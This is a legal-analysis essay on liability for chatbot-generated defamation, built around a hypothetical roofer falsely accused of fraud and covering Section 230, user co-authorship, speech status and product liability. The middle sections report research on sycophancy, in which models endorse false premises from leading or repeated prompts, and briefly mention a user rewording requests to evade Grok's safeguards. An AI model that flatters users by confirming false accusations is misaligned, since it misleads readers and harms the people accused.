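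On this account, the developer is protected for the complaint about the rain and for a fair paraphrase of it. But "combined unrelated information" accurately describes the licence sentence, so two of the view's more careful defenders concede that the developer is not protected for that sentence or the one about fraud.

They also noticed that proof would be difficult because ChatGPT did not record where its answers came from. Nobody could tell whether it had repeated an existing statement or produced the same words independently. They expected courts to ignore the mechanism and ask whether the statement was in the corpus. That test seems workable, at least for a party with access to the corpus. They added that it would give a developer a reason to look for the source after a complaint, since finding it would secure Section 230 immunity and let the developer remove the passage. The statute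 wouldn't require the removal, though.

Bambauer and Surdeanu seem to concede more than they need to when they say that having people choose training text and rank the model's answers "might well place OpenAI outside" the statute's protection. Those people were teaching the model a general manner of answering. Unless the ranking contributed to what was unlawful about the customer's review, it shouldn't remove the developer's immunity for repeating it.

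Crowell & Moring compares a platform to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the quality of the water that passes through it. The comparison fits *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which a federal appeals court protected Facebook from liability for algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users, because Facebook had created none of that content. The firm asks, but does not answer, what happens if the owner adds its own water.

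In an August 2026 alert, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies on how to keep this argument available. It recommends that they label generated text and document their guardrails against hallucinations, so that they can show an output to be "derivative of user speech". It also warns that chatbots which synthesise users' data into advice or a conclusion may not be protected, so the firm evidently doesn't think its clients can count on winning.

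### A crime, an ellipsis and a name

Miers and *Authorbots* both rely on *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found an entry from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarises Texas court opinions. The entry, which Goldman reproduces in *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?*, contained the words "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N", then an ellipsis, then "Colin O'Kroley v. Pringle". O'Kroley's case had nothing to do with children, but it came directly after one that did. Someone who read only the Google entry could have taken the crime to be his, though clicking on the link would have shown that the two cases were unrelated.

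O'Kroley sued Google and others over a search entry and lost. Sutton (2016), in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc*, accepted that Google had performed some "automated editorial acts" and had left the entry up after O'Kroley complained, but he considered these a publisher's traditional functions. He then asked whether Google's changes had materially contributed to what was allegedly unlawful about the entry. O'Kroley pointed to the ellipsis that connected him to the crime, but Sutton replied that Google had not added it, because it "was already in the Texas Advance Sheet's case preview".

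Tasker's licence sentence looks like the same kind of accident. Nobody at either company meant any harm, but in both cases an automated system processed two accurate records about different people, and a reader could come away believing something neither record supports.

However, the ellipsis makes *O'Kroley* a weaker precedent for merged summaries than its facts suggest. Google reproduced text that someone else had already placed together, whereas the chatbot combined separate web pages about the two Orrin Taskers. Google's entry also left the reader to infer the connection, while the chatbot stated it in a complete sentence. Miers describes *O'Kroley* as protecting snippets that "summarize" web pages, but Sutton's reasoning is about reproducing text.

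The court also had little occasion, in its five-page opinion, to consider where automated editing ends and writing begins. O'Kroley had no lawyer, and his arguments included an irrelevant claim under the Eighteenth Amendment, the Prohibition amendment.

### Newer cases

*Ryan v. X Corp.* mentions generative AI. Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art and promoted it on X, sued after the company suspended seven of his accounts. He objected to X's use of an AI system to moderate content. In December 2024, Judge William Orrick found no authority for the idea that using AI made X lose its Section 230 immunity. According to Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, Orrick reasoned that it didn't matter whether X, its AI system or both had decided on the suspensions, because the content was Ryan's own.

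In Ryan's case, the AI had helped decide whether his posts stayed up, which did not change who wrote them. He was not complaining about anything the AI had written, so the case applies to generated text only by analogy. Orrick also held that X's terms of service defeated all of Ryan's claims, so X would have won without the statute.

Goldman draws a much broader principle from such cases, that third-party content stays third-party content "throughout its life cycle, regardless of what happens to it". That would protect nearly every merged sentence, and would seem to protect even the editor who deletes the word "not", contrary to *Roommates.com*. The principle works well for moving, ranking or removing a text, but much less well for changing what it says.

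Judges were still applying the statute to ordinary search results in 2025. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that an Illinois trial court rejected the idea that Google published articles which merely appeared in a search for the plaintiff's name. But in *Riganian v. LiveRamp*, decided that July, a federal court in California held that LiveRamp was an information content provider for the "identity profiles" it allegedly compiled from people's online and offline activities and offered for sale. Goldman objects to part of the reasoning, which denies immunity to a company that "shapes" content. *Riganian* is still an awkward case for developers, because a chatbot's paragraph about a roofer looks more like a short profile than like a list of links.

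### A map pin that nobody placed

A damaging statement that appears in no source is the hardest case for this view. The best reply comes from a lawsuit that fourteen locksmith companies brought against Google, Microsoft and Yahoo because their map results were full of scam businesses that pretended to be local. Some scammers gave exact street addresses. Others said only that they served the Washington area and listed a phone number with the local 202 area code. For the latter, the plaintiffs alleged, the search engines put a pin at an arbitrary spot in the area.

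No scammer had named that spot, so the pin gave a more specific location than any source did. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC*, Garland (2019) nevertheless held the search engines immune. He reasoned that the scammers' information limited where the pin could go, and that the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. He compared the pins to Yelp's star ratings, which another court had protected even though Yelp calculates the average itself. A developer can use these examples to argue that software may still be passing on other people's information when it produces a statement nobody wrote.

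This is a good argument for some generated text. If ten customers complain about delays in reviews and a chatbot writes that "several customers report delays", no customer wrote that sentence, but the reviews support it just as they would support a low star rating. A court that followed Garland could protect the chatbot's sentence.

It does not protect the accusation of fraud, because nothing in Tasker's sources pointed towards fraud, whereas the pin fell inside the area the scammer had claimed to serve. Garland said in a footnote that he was not protecting all information derived from third parties, and stressed that the pins "hew to" their sources. At oral argument, the search engines suggested that they would be immune even if they made up addresses entirely. Garland called the suggestion remarkable and rejected it, because a made-up address would not be information anyone else had provided.

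What people have written about dishonest roofers probably explains why the model chose the words in the fraud sentence, and an advocate could still call those writings its sources. But they provided information about other roofers. If the developer knew nothing about Tasker and nobody else had accused him of fraud, the developer had no accusation to pass on. The claim that the developer "adds nothing" about the person therefore weakens the developer's case here.

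The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that strongly supports Section 230, draws a similar line. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) argues that the statute applies when a tool aggregates existing information, even defamatory information, but not when it fabricates harmful content. EFF wants courts to work out the cases in between before Congress intervenes.

As a fallback argument about fabricated statements, Bambauer and Surdeanu doubt that a plaintiff could prove even negligence when no mind produced the sentence. They also think liability would be nearly useless as a deterrent, since any chatbot that makes errors will eventually make one about a person. The deterrence claim seems too strong. The number of such errors matters, and a developer that cannot prevent every false accusation may still be able to prevent many of them. Bambauer and Surdeanu themselves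 note in a footnote that GPT-4 hallucinated less than earlier versions.

### Small developers and lawful answers

Much of the support for this view comes from worry about the consequences of rejecting it. Miers wrote in Techdirt that many independent developers offered their own chatbots and could not afford the lawsuits that Section 230 usually stops. Without that protection, they would have to anticipate every query that might produce something harmful. Users could also bait a model into an unlawful answer and sue over it, turning the product into what Miers called a "perpetual litigation machine".

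Perault accepts most of this, although he thinks the statute doesn't apply. Miers quotes him as predicting that companies would narrow what their models do, face different rules in different states, and "inevitably censor legitimate speech as well". He expected start-ups to suffer more than Google or Microsoft, which can pay the legal costs. The policy argument is stronger because someone on the other side of the legal question shares it.

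The worry about lawful speech is the stronger part of the argument. A developer that fears libel suits could have its model refuse to discuss named tradespeople at all. The homeowner would then lose accurate complaints along with invented ones, and honest roofers would lose their good reviews. Plaintiffs baiting a model into defaming them is less of a danger in libel, because an answer that only the plaintiff has read has not been published in the legal sense.

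The concern for small developers is real, but that doesn't mean Congress has already addressed it. The concern is also stronger for some of the three sentences than for others. Immunity for copied and fairly summarised text would spare a small company many of the suits that a search engine avoids. Extending it to inventions would protect statements that injure people and have little value to anyone. Bambauer and Surdeanu thought the harm would be small because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously, but that judgment was about 2023 and is hard to rely on now that Google puts generated summaries above its search results.

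### What the defence is worth since August 2026

Winning this argument has been less useful since August 10, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), No. 24-7032, that companies cannot immediately appeal a denial of Section 230 protection. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect adolescents. Meta wanted to appeal immediately after the trial judge let many of the claims continue despite Section 230.

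A party in federal court can normally appeal only after the case is over. A narrow exception allows an earlier appeal of a ruling that conclusively settles an important question, separate from the merits, which a higher court could not effectively review later. Meta said its case qualified because Section 230 provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, and a company loses a right not to face trial once the trial happens.

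Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read those words as a rule about which state laws survive. She wrote that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit explicitly, and she cited statutes that do so. Section 230 therefore provides a defence to liability, which an appeals court can enforce after judgment. She added that the defence was not separate from the merits, because a court has to examine the plaintiffs' allegations to apply it.

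The ruling angered the statute's defenders, and EFF called the result absurd. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argued that Section 230 protects speech entirely through early dismissal, since many sites would delete a post rather than pay to defend it. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, also relay an objection from Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute. He says Congress deliberately added the "no cause of action" sentence to pre-empt litigation, and that Nguyen misread the drafting history.

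Kosseff may be right about the history, but companies lost less than Masnick's headline implies. The Ninth Circuit had never decided that they could appeal such rulings immediately, and the only appeals court to directly consider the question, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, had said they couldn't. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start. It can also ask for permission to appeal early, although the trial judge had denied Meta that permission for a previous order.

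Suppose Tasker sues in a federal court in California. The developer has a good chance of ending the claim over the rain complaint early by pointing to the customer's review, particularly if Tasker's own legal complaint shows where the words came from. Garland noted that Section 230 justifies dismissal at this stage only if the defence is evident from the legal complaint itself.

Tasker would allege that no page makes the other two accusations. The developer would then probably lose its motion to dismiss, as Meta did in *Bouck*, and have to hand over evidence about its training corpus and retrieved pages. If that evidence included an old forum post accusing Tasker of defrauding the elderly, the developer might still win on that accusation, but only after paying for much of a lawsuit. Google could afford that, but the independent developers Miers had in mind might have to settle before anyone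 found the post.

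## The case that the user and the developer produce the output together

The homeowner asked only whether Tasker Roofing was any good, but other users include an accusation in their prompts. A customer who has heard a rumour might ask why Tasker lost his licence. A competitor might tell the chatbot to write a review accusing him of fraud. In both cases the accusation comes at least partly from the user, and a rule based only on the developer and the training corpus doesn't account for the user's contribution.

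The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes the difficulty of attributing an output to either the user, who starts the exchange but doesn't control the answer, or the developer, who builds the model but doesn't choose the particular response. Treating them as joint producers avoids having to attribute the output to only one of them. It also fits how a model works, because the user's prompt is part of the model's input.

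### Several providers for one statement

Section 230 allows one sentence to have two providers, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. In *Bouck*, the suit over scam advertisements, Seeborg reasoned that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating the advertisements, both Meta and the scammers had provided them, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy.

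Under joint authorship, a developer therefore loses the protection for any statement it helped to make unlawful, even if the user did most of the work. The user's share of the work then matters in deciding who was at fault and who pays.

Some lawyers draw the opposite conclusion from the user's role. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an article by Louis Shaheen, who argues that the statute shields generative AI companies because their outputs stem from third-party users. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* mentions that Congress could also declare developers not liable for content that users direct their models to generate. A lot would depend on the meaning of "direct", since the homeowner directed the chatbot to answer a question that didn't call for an accusation.

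A more careful approach separates what the user typed from what the model added. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, applies it to the answers that Grok, the social network X's chatbot, gives when users ask whether a video is real. Villanueva argues that Grok's answer may be separate information from the post it is about. The argument relies on *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over inaccuracies that a company had allegedly introduced while processing public records. The same separation works for prompts, though no court has yet adopted a clear rule for Grok's situation.

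### From a neutral question to a request for libel

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, compared four prompts that might each produce a false report that a man named Brian Lee had committed a crime. In the first, the user asks what the model can say about Lee, and in the second, what crimes he has committed. In the third, the user asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. In the fourth, the user asks for a story about a robbery by a person of that name.

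They thought the system would be making a false factual assertion if it answered the open question by alleging a robbery, and probably also if it answered the question about crimes that way. The story is different because the user asked for fiction and knows it is fiction. If the user forwards it as fact, the user may be liable, but the company shouldn't be. They found the request for factual support ambiguous because the model might be making up a story on request or supporting something the user believes.

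They treated text that the user supplies as a separate matter. If a user puts examples or new information into the prompt and the model reuses them, they wrote, the model behaves more like a platform that copies what its users provide. The same approach gives these results for Tasker, assuming again that every accusation is false:

| Prompt | What the user supplies | Who contributed the unlawful part |
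|---|---|---|
| "Is Tasker Roofing any good?" | a name and a topic | the developer, for whatever the model invents or wrongly merges |
| "Why did Orrin Tasker lose his licence?" | a false premise | the user for the premise, the developer for confirming it and adding to it |
| "Summarise this e-mail from my neighbour about Tasker." | an accusation in someone else's words | the neighbour, unless the summary makes the accusation worse |
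| "Write a review saying Tasker cheats elderly customers." | the accusation | the user, and the developer for false details nobody requested |

The user's and developer's contributions are hardest to separate when the user asks a leading question. The customer already believes that Tasker lost his licence, so an answer that repeats this gives the customer little new information. The answer does damage by appearing to confirm the belief, especially if it adds a date and a reason. Those additions seem to be the developer's contribution. A developer would reply that the user provoked them, as Google has argued about Starbuck's prompts, which it considers manipulative. But a company can also supply the leading words itself through autocomplete, a feature that came up in the Munich case.

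With the e-mail, the answer depends on small changes of wording. If the neighbour wrote that Tasker "took a deposit and never came back", a summary that reports this fairly condenses someone else's statement. Changing the wording to "stole a deposit" adds an accusation of theft, much like the editor's removal of the word "not" in *Roommates.com*.

The law on requests for libel has changed most since 2023. Henderson and colleagues thought holding users liable might make more sense the more their elaborate prompts shape the output. A user who evades a model's safeguards might count as a "superseding cause", meaning a later act that relieves an earlier party of responsibility. But they left open a claim that the developer should have taken better precautions.

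xAI, the company behind Grok, relied on similar reasoning in July 2026 when it sued a user for the first time. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the company alleges that Grok refused the user's requests and that the user kept altering them to get around the safeguards.

*Bouck* supports the opposite view, even though the scammers allegedly wanted fraudulent advertisements. Baran and colleagues read the ruling as attributing text to Meta's tool if the algorithm selected it without an explicit request in the prompt. In the companion case, *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had spread what the scammers wrote. Seeborg contrasted that case with *Bouck*, where Meta was allegedly "a genuine co-conspirator in the creation of the offending content", as quoted on Eric Goldman's blog.

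Suppose the competitor asks for a review saying that Tasker cheats elderly customers, and the model adds that he billed a widow $9,000 for work he never did. The general accusation is the competitor's, but under *Bouck* the added claim is also the developer's. If the model only corrects the competitor's grammar, *Suddeth* is the closer precedent.

Losing immunity for the widow wouldn't by itself make the developer liable. The competitor knows the story is false, so the answer misleads nobody until the competitor posts it. Tasker would have to show that the developer was at fault for helping produce something the competitor was likely to publish. That seems possible if the prompt openly asked for a review, and much harder if it asked for a short story.

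### How much the wording of a prompt changes the answer

The case for shared authorship is stronger if a model's answer depends on how the user puts the question. Researchers call a model's excessive tendency to accommodate its user "sycophancy". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines the factual kind as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false.

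NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims, tests chatbots with prompts much like the ones in the table. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* reports that Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral, provided false information in French for one of ten neutral prompts, seven of ten leading prompts and nine of ten malign prompts. The malign prompts asked the chatbot to turn the false claim into material for social media, according to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*.

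Ten prompts of each kind is a small sample, and one chatbot can't represent all chatbots. But adding a false premise raised the count from one to seven, which is a large increase. Developers may object that such prompts are traps. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers that some users do have assumptions they want a chatbot to validate.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a larger test of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers turned wrong answers from multiple-choice exams into 2,685 false statements across five languages. In some prompts, they asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about the statement or a professor asked for academic papers on it, and neither questioned it.

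Across the student and professor prompts, 65.3% of answers contained some pushback, and most models pushed back less often than when asked directly. Overall, 29.4% of answers combined pushback with affirmation, which made them ambiguous, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. In a study with 300 people, the researchers found that ambiguous pushback may fail to correct a reader's mistaken belief. If an answer first calls the customer's question about Tasker's licence insightful and later mentions that the records are unclear, the customer could still believe the rumour.

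A persistent user has more influence over the output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had shown they could answer. It found that the models switched to a wrong answer more often when the user repeated an opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

None of these tests involved accusations against obscure private people. The effect could be stronger for Tasker, because a model has little information about him that could contradict a user, but that is a guess. A model that searches the web and finds nothing might instead decline to confirm the rumour.

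*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives the shared-authorship view some further support. It finds that when a prompt contains both a user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often side with the source. This suggests that models that seem to flatter a user are partly treating the user's statement as evidence. If so, the customer who repeats a rumour is one of the sources of the answer.

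But the developer decides how much weight such a source gets. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. When users expressed false beliefs, the warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher. A company that chooses a friendlier manner for commercial reasons may therefore also make its model more likely to agree with false accusations.

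Developers can reduce a model's agreement with the user too, but telling the model to ignore the user's premise isn't reliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse in some models. Having a model consider how it would answer under both the user's assumption and the opposite one brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most models, though Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions and tended to disagree with the user.

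The results also differ a great deal between companies. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard asked voice chatbots to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The user's wording can't account for that difference, so even a malicious prompt doesn't make the user solely responsible for the output.

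### Who owns the answer, and who wrote it

Developers already have a rule that assigns the output to the user. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the user owns the output, is responsible for ensuring it breaks no law, and must check its accuracy before using or sharing it. The terms also state that incorrect or offensive output "does not represent OpenAI's views".

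One clause bars users from relying on what the service writes about a person in any way that could affect that person legally or materially. Read literally, it forbids the homeowner to turn Tasker down because of what ChatGPT wrote about him, even though deciding whether to turn him down is an obvious reason to have asked.

The assignment of ownership applies "as between you and OpenAI", and Tasker isn't a party to the terms, so it can't take away his claim against the company or create one against the user. The terms may still affect who ultimately pays, because they require business users to reimburse OpenAI for claims by outsiders that arise from their use of the service. If the competitor wrote the fake review through a business account under such terms, the developer could try to recover its legal costs from the competitor.

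US copyright policy counts against treating the user as an author of the output. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect generated output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn't Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the Office's conclusion that, with current generally available technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. The Office reasoned that prompts are instructions that convey "unprotectible ideas" and that users don't control how the system processes them (HHR Art Law, 2025).

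A developer therefore tells users that they own text which, in the Office's view, they generally did not write. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a company can transfer whatever rights it has ("if any", in the words of OpenAI's terms) without making the recipient an author.

The Copyright Office's reasoning helps the homeowner, who had no control over how a question about a roofer became an accusation of fraud. It applies less well to the competitor, because copyright protects only the expression of an idea, while in libel the idea itself may cause all the harm. The competitor could not copyright a claim as bare as "Tasker cheats elderly customers," but that claim is still the damaging part of the review. Copyright and libel law treat the pasted e-mail more alike, because the Office accepts that copyright can cover a human-authored work that remains perceptible in the output.

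### Looking yourself up, and passing an answer on

Plaintiffs often discover a false answer by asking the model about themselves, but Henderson and colleagues note that this doesn't count as publication. Tasker can use his own test to show that the model produces the accusation, and he can attach the result to a complaint to put the developer on notice. For a libel claim, he still needs to show that the homeowner or someone else read the accusation.

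A user who passes the answer on has published it, whether in a text to one friend or in a public post. To be liable, the user must also be at fault. Henderson and colleagues point out that an effective warning puts the user on notice that the answer may be false, which may make the user more liable for repeating it. If the developer's terms require users to check output before sharing it, Tasker's lawyer could cite that as further evidence that the homeowner should have been careful.

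An unsuspecting user may avoid liability, especially if the statement concerns a public figure. Henderson and colleagues worried that nobody would then be liable, since the developer might also lack the required state of mind. They expected users to face a greater risk of liability than companies and found this troubling. They proposed dropping the state-of-mind requirement for generated statements and asking whether the developer had followed standard practices for reducing false ones.

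Section 230 protects a "provider or user" of an online service, which makes the user's position even stranger. If the developer is the content provider, a homeowner who copies the fraud sentence into a neighbourhood forum can argue that another provider supplied it, a defence the homeowner would not have for repeating the sentence to a neighbour in person.

The online defence isn't certain, though. A chatbot's private answer may not count as material submitted for posting, which *Roommates.com* required. Even if it does, the competitor asked for the accusation, which makes them a provider "in part", so they should lose the defence.

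### What sharing the blame would mean for Tasker

Tasker didn't choose the chatbot, accept its terms or ask the question, so dividing responsibility between the user and the developer shouldn't leave him worse off. In the original example, the homeowner's share should be zero for all three sentences, because the question contributed nothing to what made them false or damaging. The question was necessary for the answer, but so is a caller's question to a newspaper's enquiry desk, and nobody would call the caller a co-author of the reply. The developer should remain responsible for the merged and invented sentences.

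The competitor and the developer share fault for the competitor's fake review. Suppose a jury puts Tasker's losses at $100,000 and assigns 80% of the fault to the competitor and 20% to the developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, Tasker can collect $20,000 from the developer and must pursue the competitor for the rest. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which may then seek $80,000 from the competitor. American states differ on which rule applies, and some have special rules for deliberate wrongdoing.

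The choice matters a lot if the competitor is bankrupt or anonymous. A developer that pays only its own share would have a strong reason to describe the user as manipulative, since shifting blame to the user reduces what the developer owes, and Tasker can't recover the difference from someone who can't pay. Tasker would also have trouble disputing that description. He may have only a screenshot of the answer, with the prompt cropped out, while the user has the full conversation and the developer may have it in its logs.

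## The case that the output is a product and not anyone's speech

No employee of the developer meant to accuse Orrin Tasker of fraud, and the homeowner only asked whether his firm was any good. Some lawyers conclude that nobody made the accusation, because the model has no beliefs to express. On this view, Tasker is more like someone who fell off a badly designed ladder than someone a newspaper libelled.

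Most of the argument comes from two law professors. Peter Salib argues that a model's output isn't protected speech, which would remove a constitutional obstacle to holding developers liable. Nina Brown argues that product liability law could determine when they are liable. A court could accept either argument without the other.

### Looking for someone who is communicating

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) rules out each possible speaker. The model has no constitutional rights. A user asks a question to hear something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's reply would be. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so they don't cover a message that none of those people is sending.

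A model's developers are harder to rule out as speakers, because software can carry its creator's message. Salib's example is *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border agent in a totalitarian state. Its creator had to keep the scenes consistent with the game's theme. Language model developers, however, want a system that can discuss anything, including subjects OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say about, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Developers would also struggle to make a model stick to one message, since they don't write its parameters by hand and can't predict its answer to a new prompt.

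Salib argues that a developer can push a model towards certain answers in post-training without those answers becoming the developer's speech, and compares this to raising a child. A mother may teach her child to be kind, but when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother hasn't said it and may dislike Aunt Jennifer. The comparison seems right for most answers, but it works less well if a developer has trained the model to take a particular position on, say, a disputed election.

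Law professor Jane Bambauer suggests that courts might treat developers like the parents of "wandering precocious children", as Margot Kaminski recounts in Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship. Under this comparison, developers could be liable for a model's output, since parents sometimes have to pay for what an unsupervised child does.

Salib is mainly concerned with laws that would stop AI from helping people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, but his argument also has a large consequence for libel. *Sullivan* requires public figures to prove actual malice, and *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) requires private figures to prove at least some fault. Salib explains these rules as protection for the valuable speech that comes mixed with false statements. He argues that the reason for this protection disappears if the speaker has no constitutional rights.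 A state could then hold a developer liable for a false accusation no matter how careful the developer had been. The state would still have to change its own libel law, because removing a constitutional limit doesn't create a new claim.

Salib's argument doesn't help the developer under Section 230. If nobody communicated the accusation of fraud, then no *other* person provided it, and a company can be responsible for creating information without believing it.

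### The reader's right to hear it

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think the First Amendment generally protects what models write. They offer an argument based on the developer's rights, comparing the choice of training data and human feedback to a newspaper's choice of reporters. But they call the question hard when nobody could have predicted the output, and think courts may not need to answer it.

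Volokh and colleagues base their main argument on the rights of readers. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda in large part because people have an interest in receiving them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on the rights of the Americans to whom the mail was addressed, since the sender was a foreign government. Americans also have a right to read Aristotle, even though dead authors have no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, they argue, a state law restricting AI output critical of the government would keep arguments from readers, regardless of who or what composed them.

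They add that people use models to write their own speech. Courts protect someone who films the police in public because the recording can become part of what that person later says, and the same reasoning could protect using a chatbot to draft a pamphlet.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a crash makes no claim, while the homeowner can understand the sentence about Tasker, believe it and hire another roofer.

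Salib has a better reply. He accepts that readers have a constitutional interest in a model's output but thinks that interest gets weaker protection. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government deny entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak, because the government had given a legitimate reason. Salib treats the case as a guide for when Americans want to hear someone who has no First Amendment rights. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, considers it an exception.

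The disagreement is largely over which precedent fits. *Lamont* seems closer for ordinary chatbot answers because it concerned written material reaching readers at home, whereas *Mandel* was partly about control of the border.

This matters less for Tasker than one might expect, because even Volokh makes the usual exception for defamation. Tasker may still have to prove fault, and on that question the argument from readers' rights is stronger than Salib allows. If developers had to pay for every error, readers could lose accurate complaints about roofers along with false ones. The fault rules can therefore protect readers even if the output has no speaker.

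### What would count as a defect

Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) starts with the problem that defamation law depends on a state of mind, which is hard to find in a chatbot or its developers. In the introduction, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Brown proposes using product liability either as a separate claim or as a way of assessing fault within a defamation claim.

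In many American states, a plaintiff alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The court compares the two designs and doesn't need to determine anyone's state of mind. According to Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Brown's examples of possible defects include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system or to reduce hallucinations.

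Tasker's lawyer might propose a chatbot that withholds any accusation of crime or professional misconduct against a named private person unless it finds a supporting page. Experts could measure how many false accusations the check stops, how many accurate warnings it blocks, and what it costs to run. The check should catch the fraud sentence, but it would catch the licence sentence only if it could tell the two Orrin Taskers apart. The copied complaint about the rain would pass even if the check also covered ordinary complaints, because a page supports it, so a defect would be hard to show there.

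A separate product claim faces serious obstacles. Product law mostly compensates people for bodily injury and damaged property, and a rule called the economic loss doctrine often excludes purely financial losses. Brown thinks the doctrine isn't a problem, but Kaminski warns that readers may find this part of the argument "more or less convincing". Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for a book that misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible.

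Kaminski also raises a constitutional problem. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove a culpable state of mind before punishing threats, so that fear of prosecution wouldn't deter lawful speech that resembles a threat. A product claim that lets a politician avoid proving actual malice might be unconstitutional under that reasoning, though Kaminski sees some room for it. This is less of a problem for Tasker, who is a private figure.

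Brown's other proposal avoids most of these difficulties. Tasker would bring an ordinary defamation claim, which covers reputational harm, and use the design evidence to prove negligence. Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly borrows from a product case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury could count as evidence of a defect.

MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* objects that strict product liability would chill developers more than libel law chilled newspapers, since a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it. This is a good objection to holding developers liable for every false sentence, but a much weaker one to a rule that requires Tasker to identify a better design first.

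### What *Garcia* decided and left open

The best-known ruling on these questions came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with Google and the service's founders. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let most of the suit proceed.

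The defendants said the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a sales restriction on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the characters to video game characters but had not explained what made the two alike or, in her words, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

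Conway therefore did not hold that the output *isn't* speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* likewise ties her refusal to the early stage of the case. The order still alarmed free-speech advocates. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called the analysis cursory and objected that it presumed the output to be non-expressive. FIRE has a point. Conway said the defendants still had to show that the users' rights were involved, which in her view required the output to be expressive. She then asked whether a human had made an expressive choice, but did not explain why a listener's right should depend on one.

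On product liability, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction helps Garcia more than it would help Tasker. Garcia could describe the alleged defects, such as the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems, without quoting anything a character wrote, but Tasker can't explain his injury without quoting the sentence. *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the focus on design in *Garcia* as an attempt to avoid First Amendment scrutiny. A product claim like Tasker's would be easier to attack on First Amendment grounds.

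The court refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), and AEI reports that the case has since settled. No appeals court reviewed the order.

The First Amendment question has come up again in Florida, where a widow alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit because it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply to the company's First Amendment defence. A ruling on that defence could address what Conway left open.

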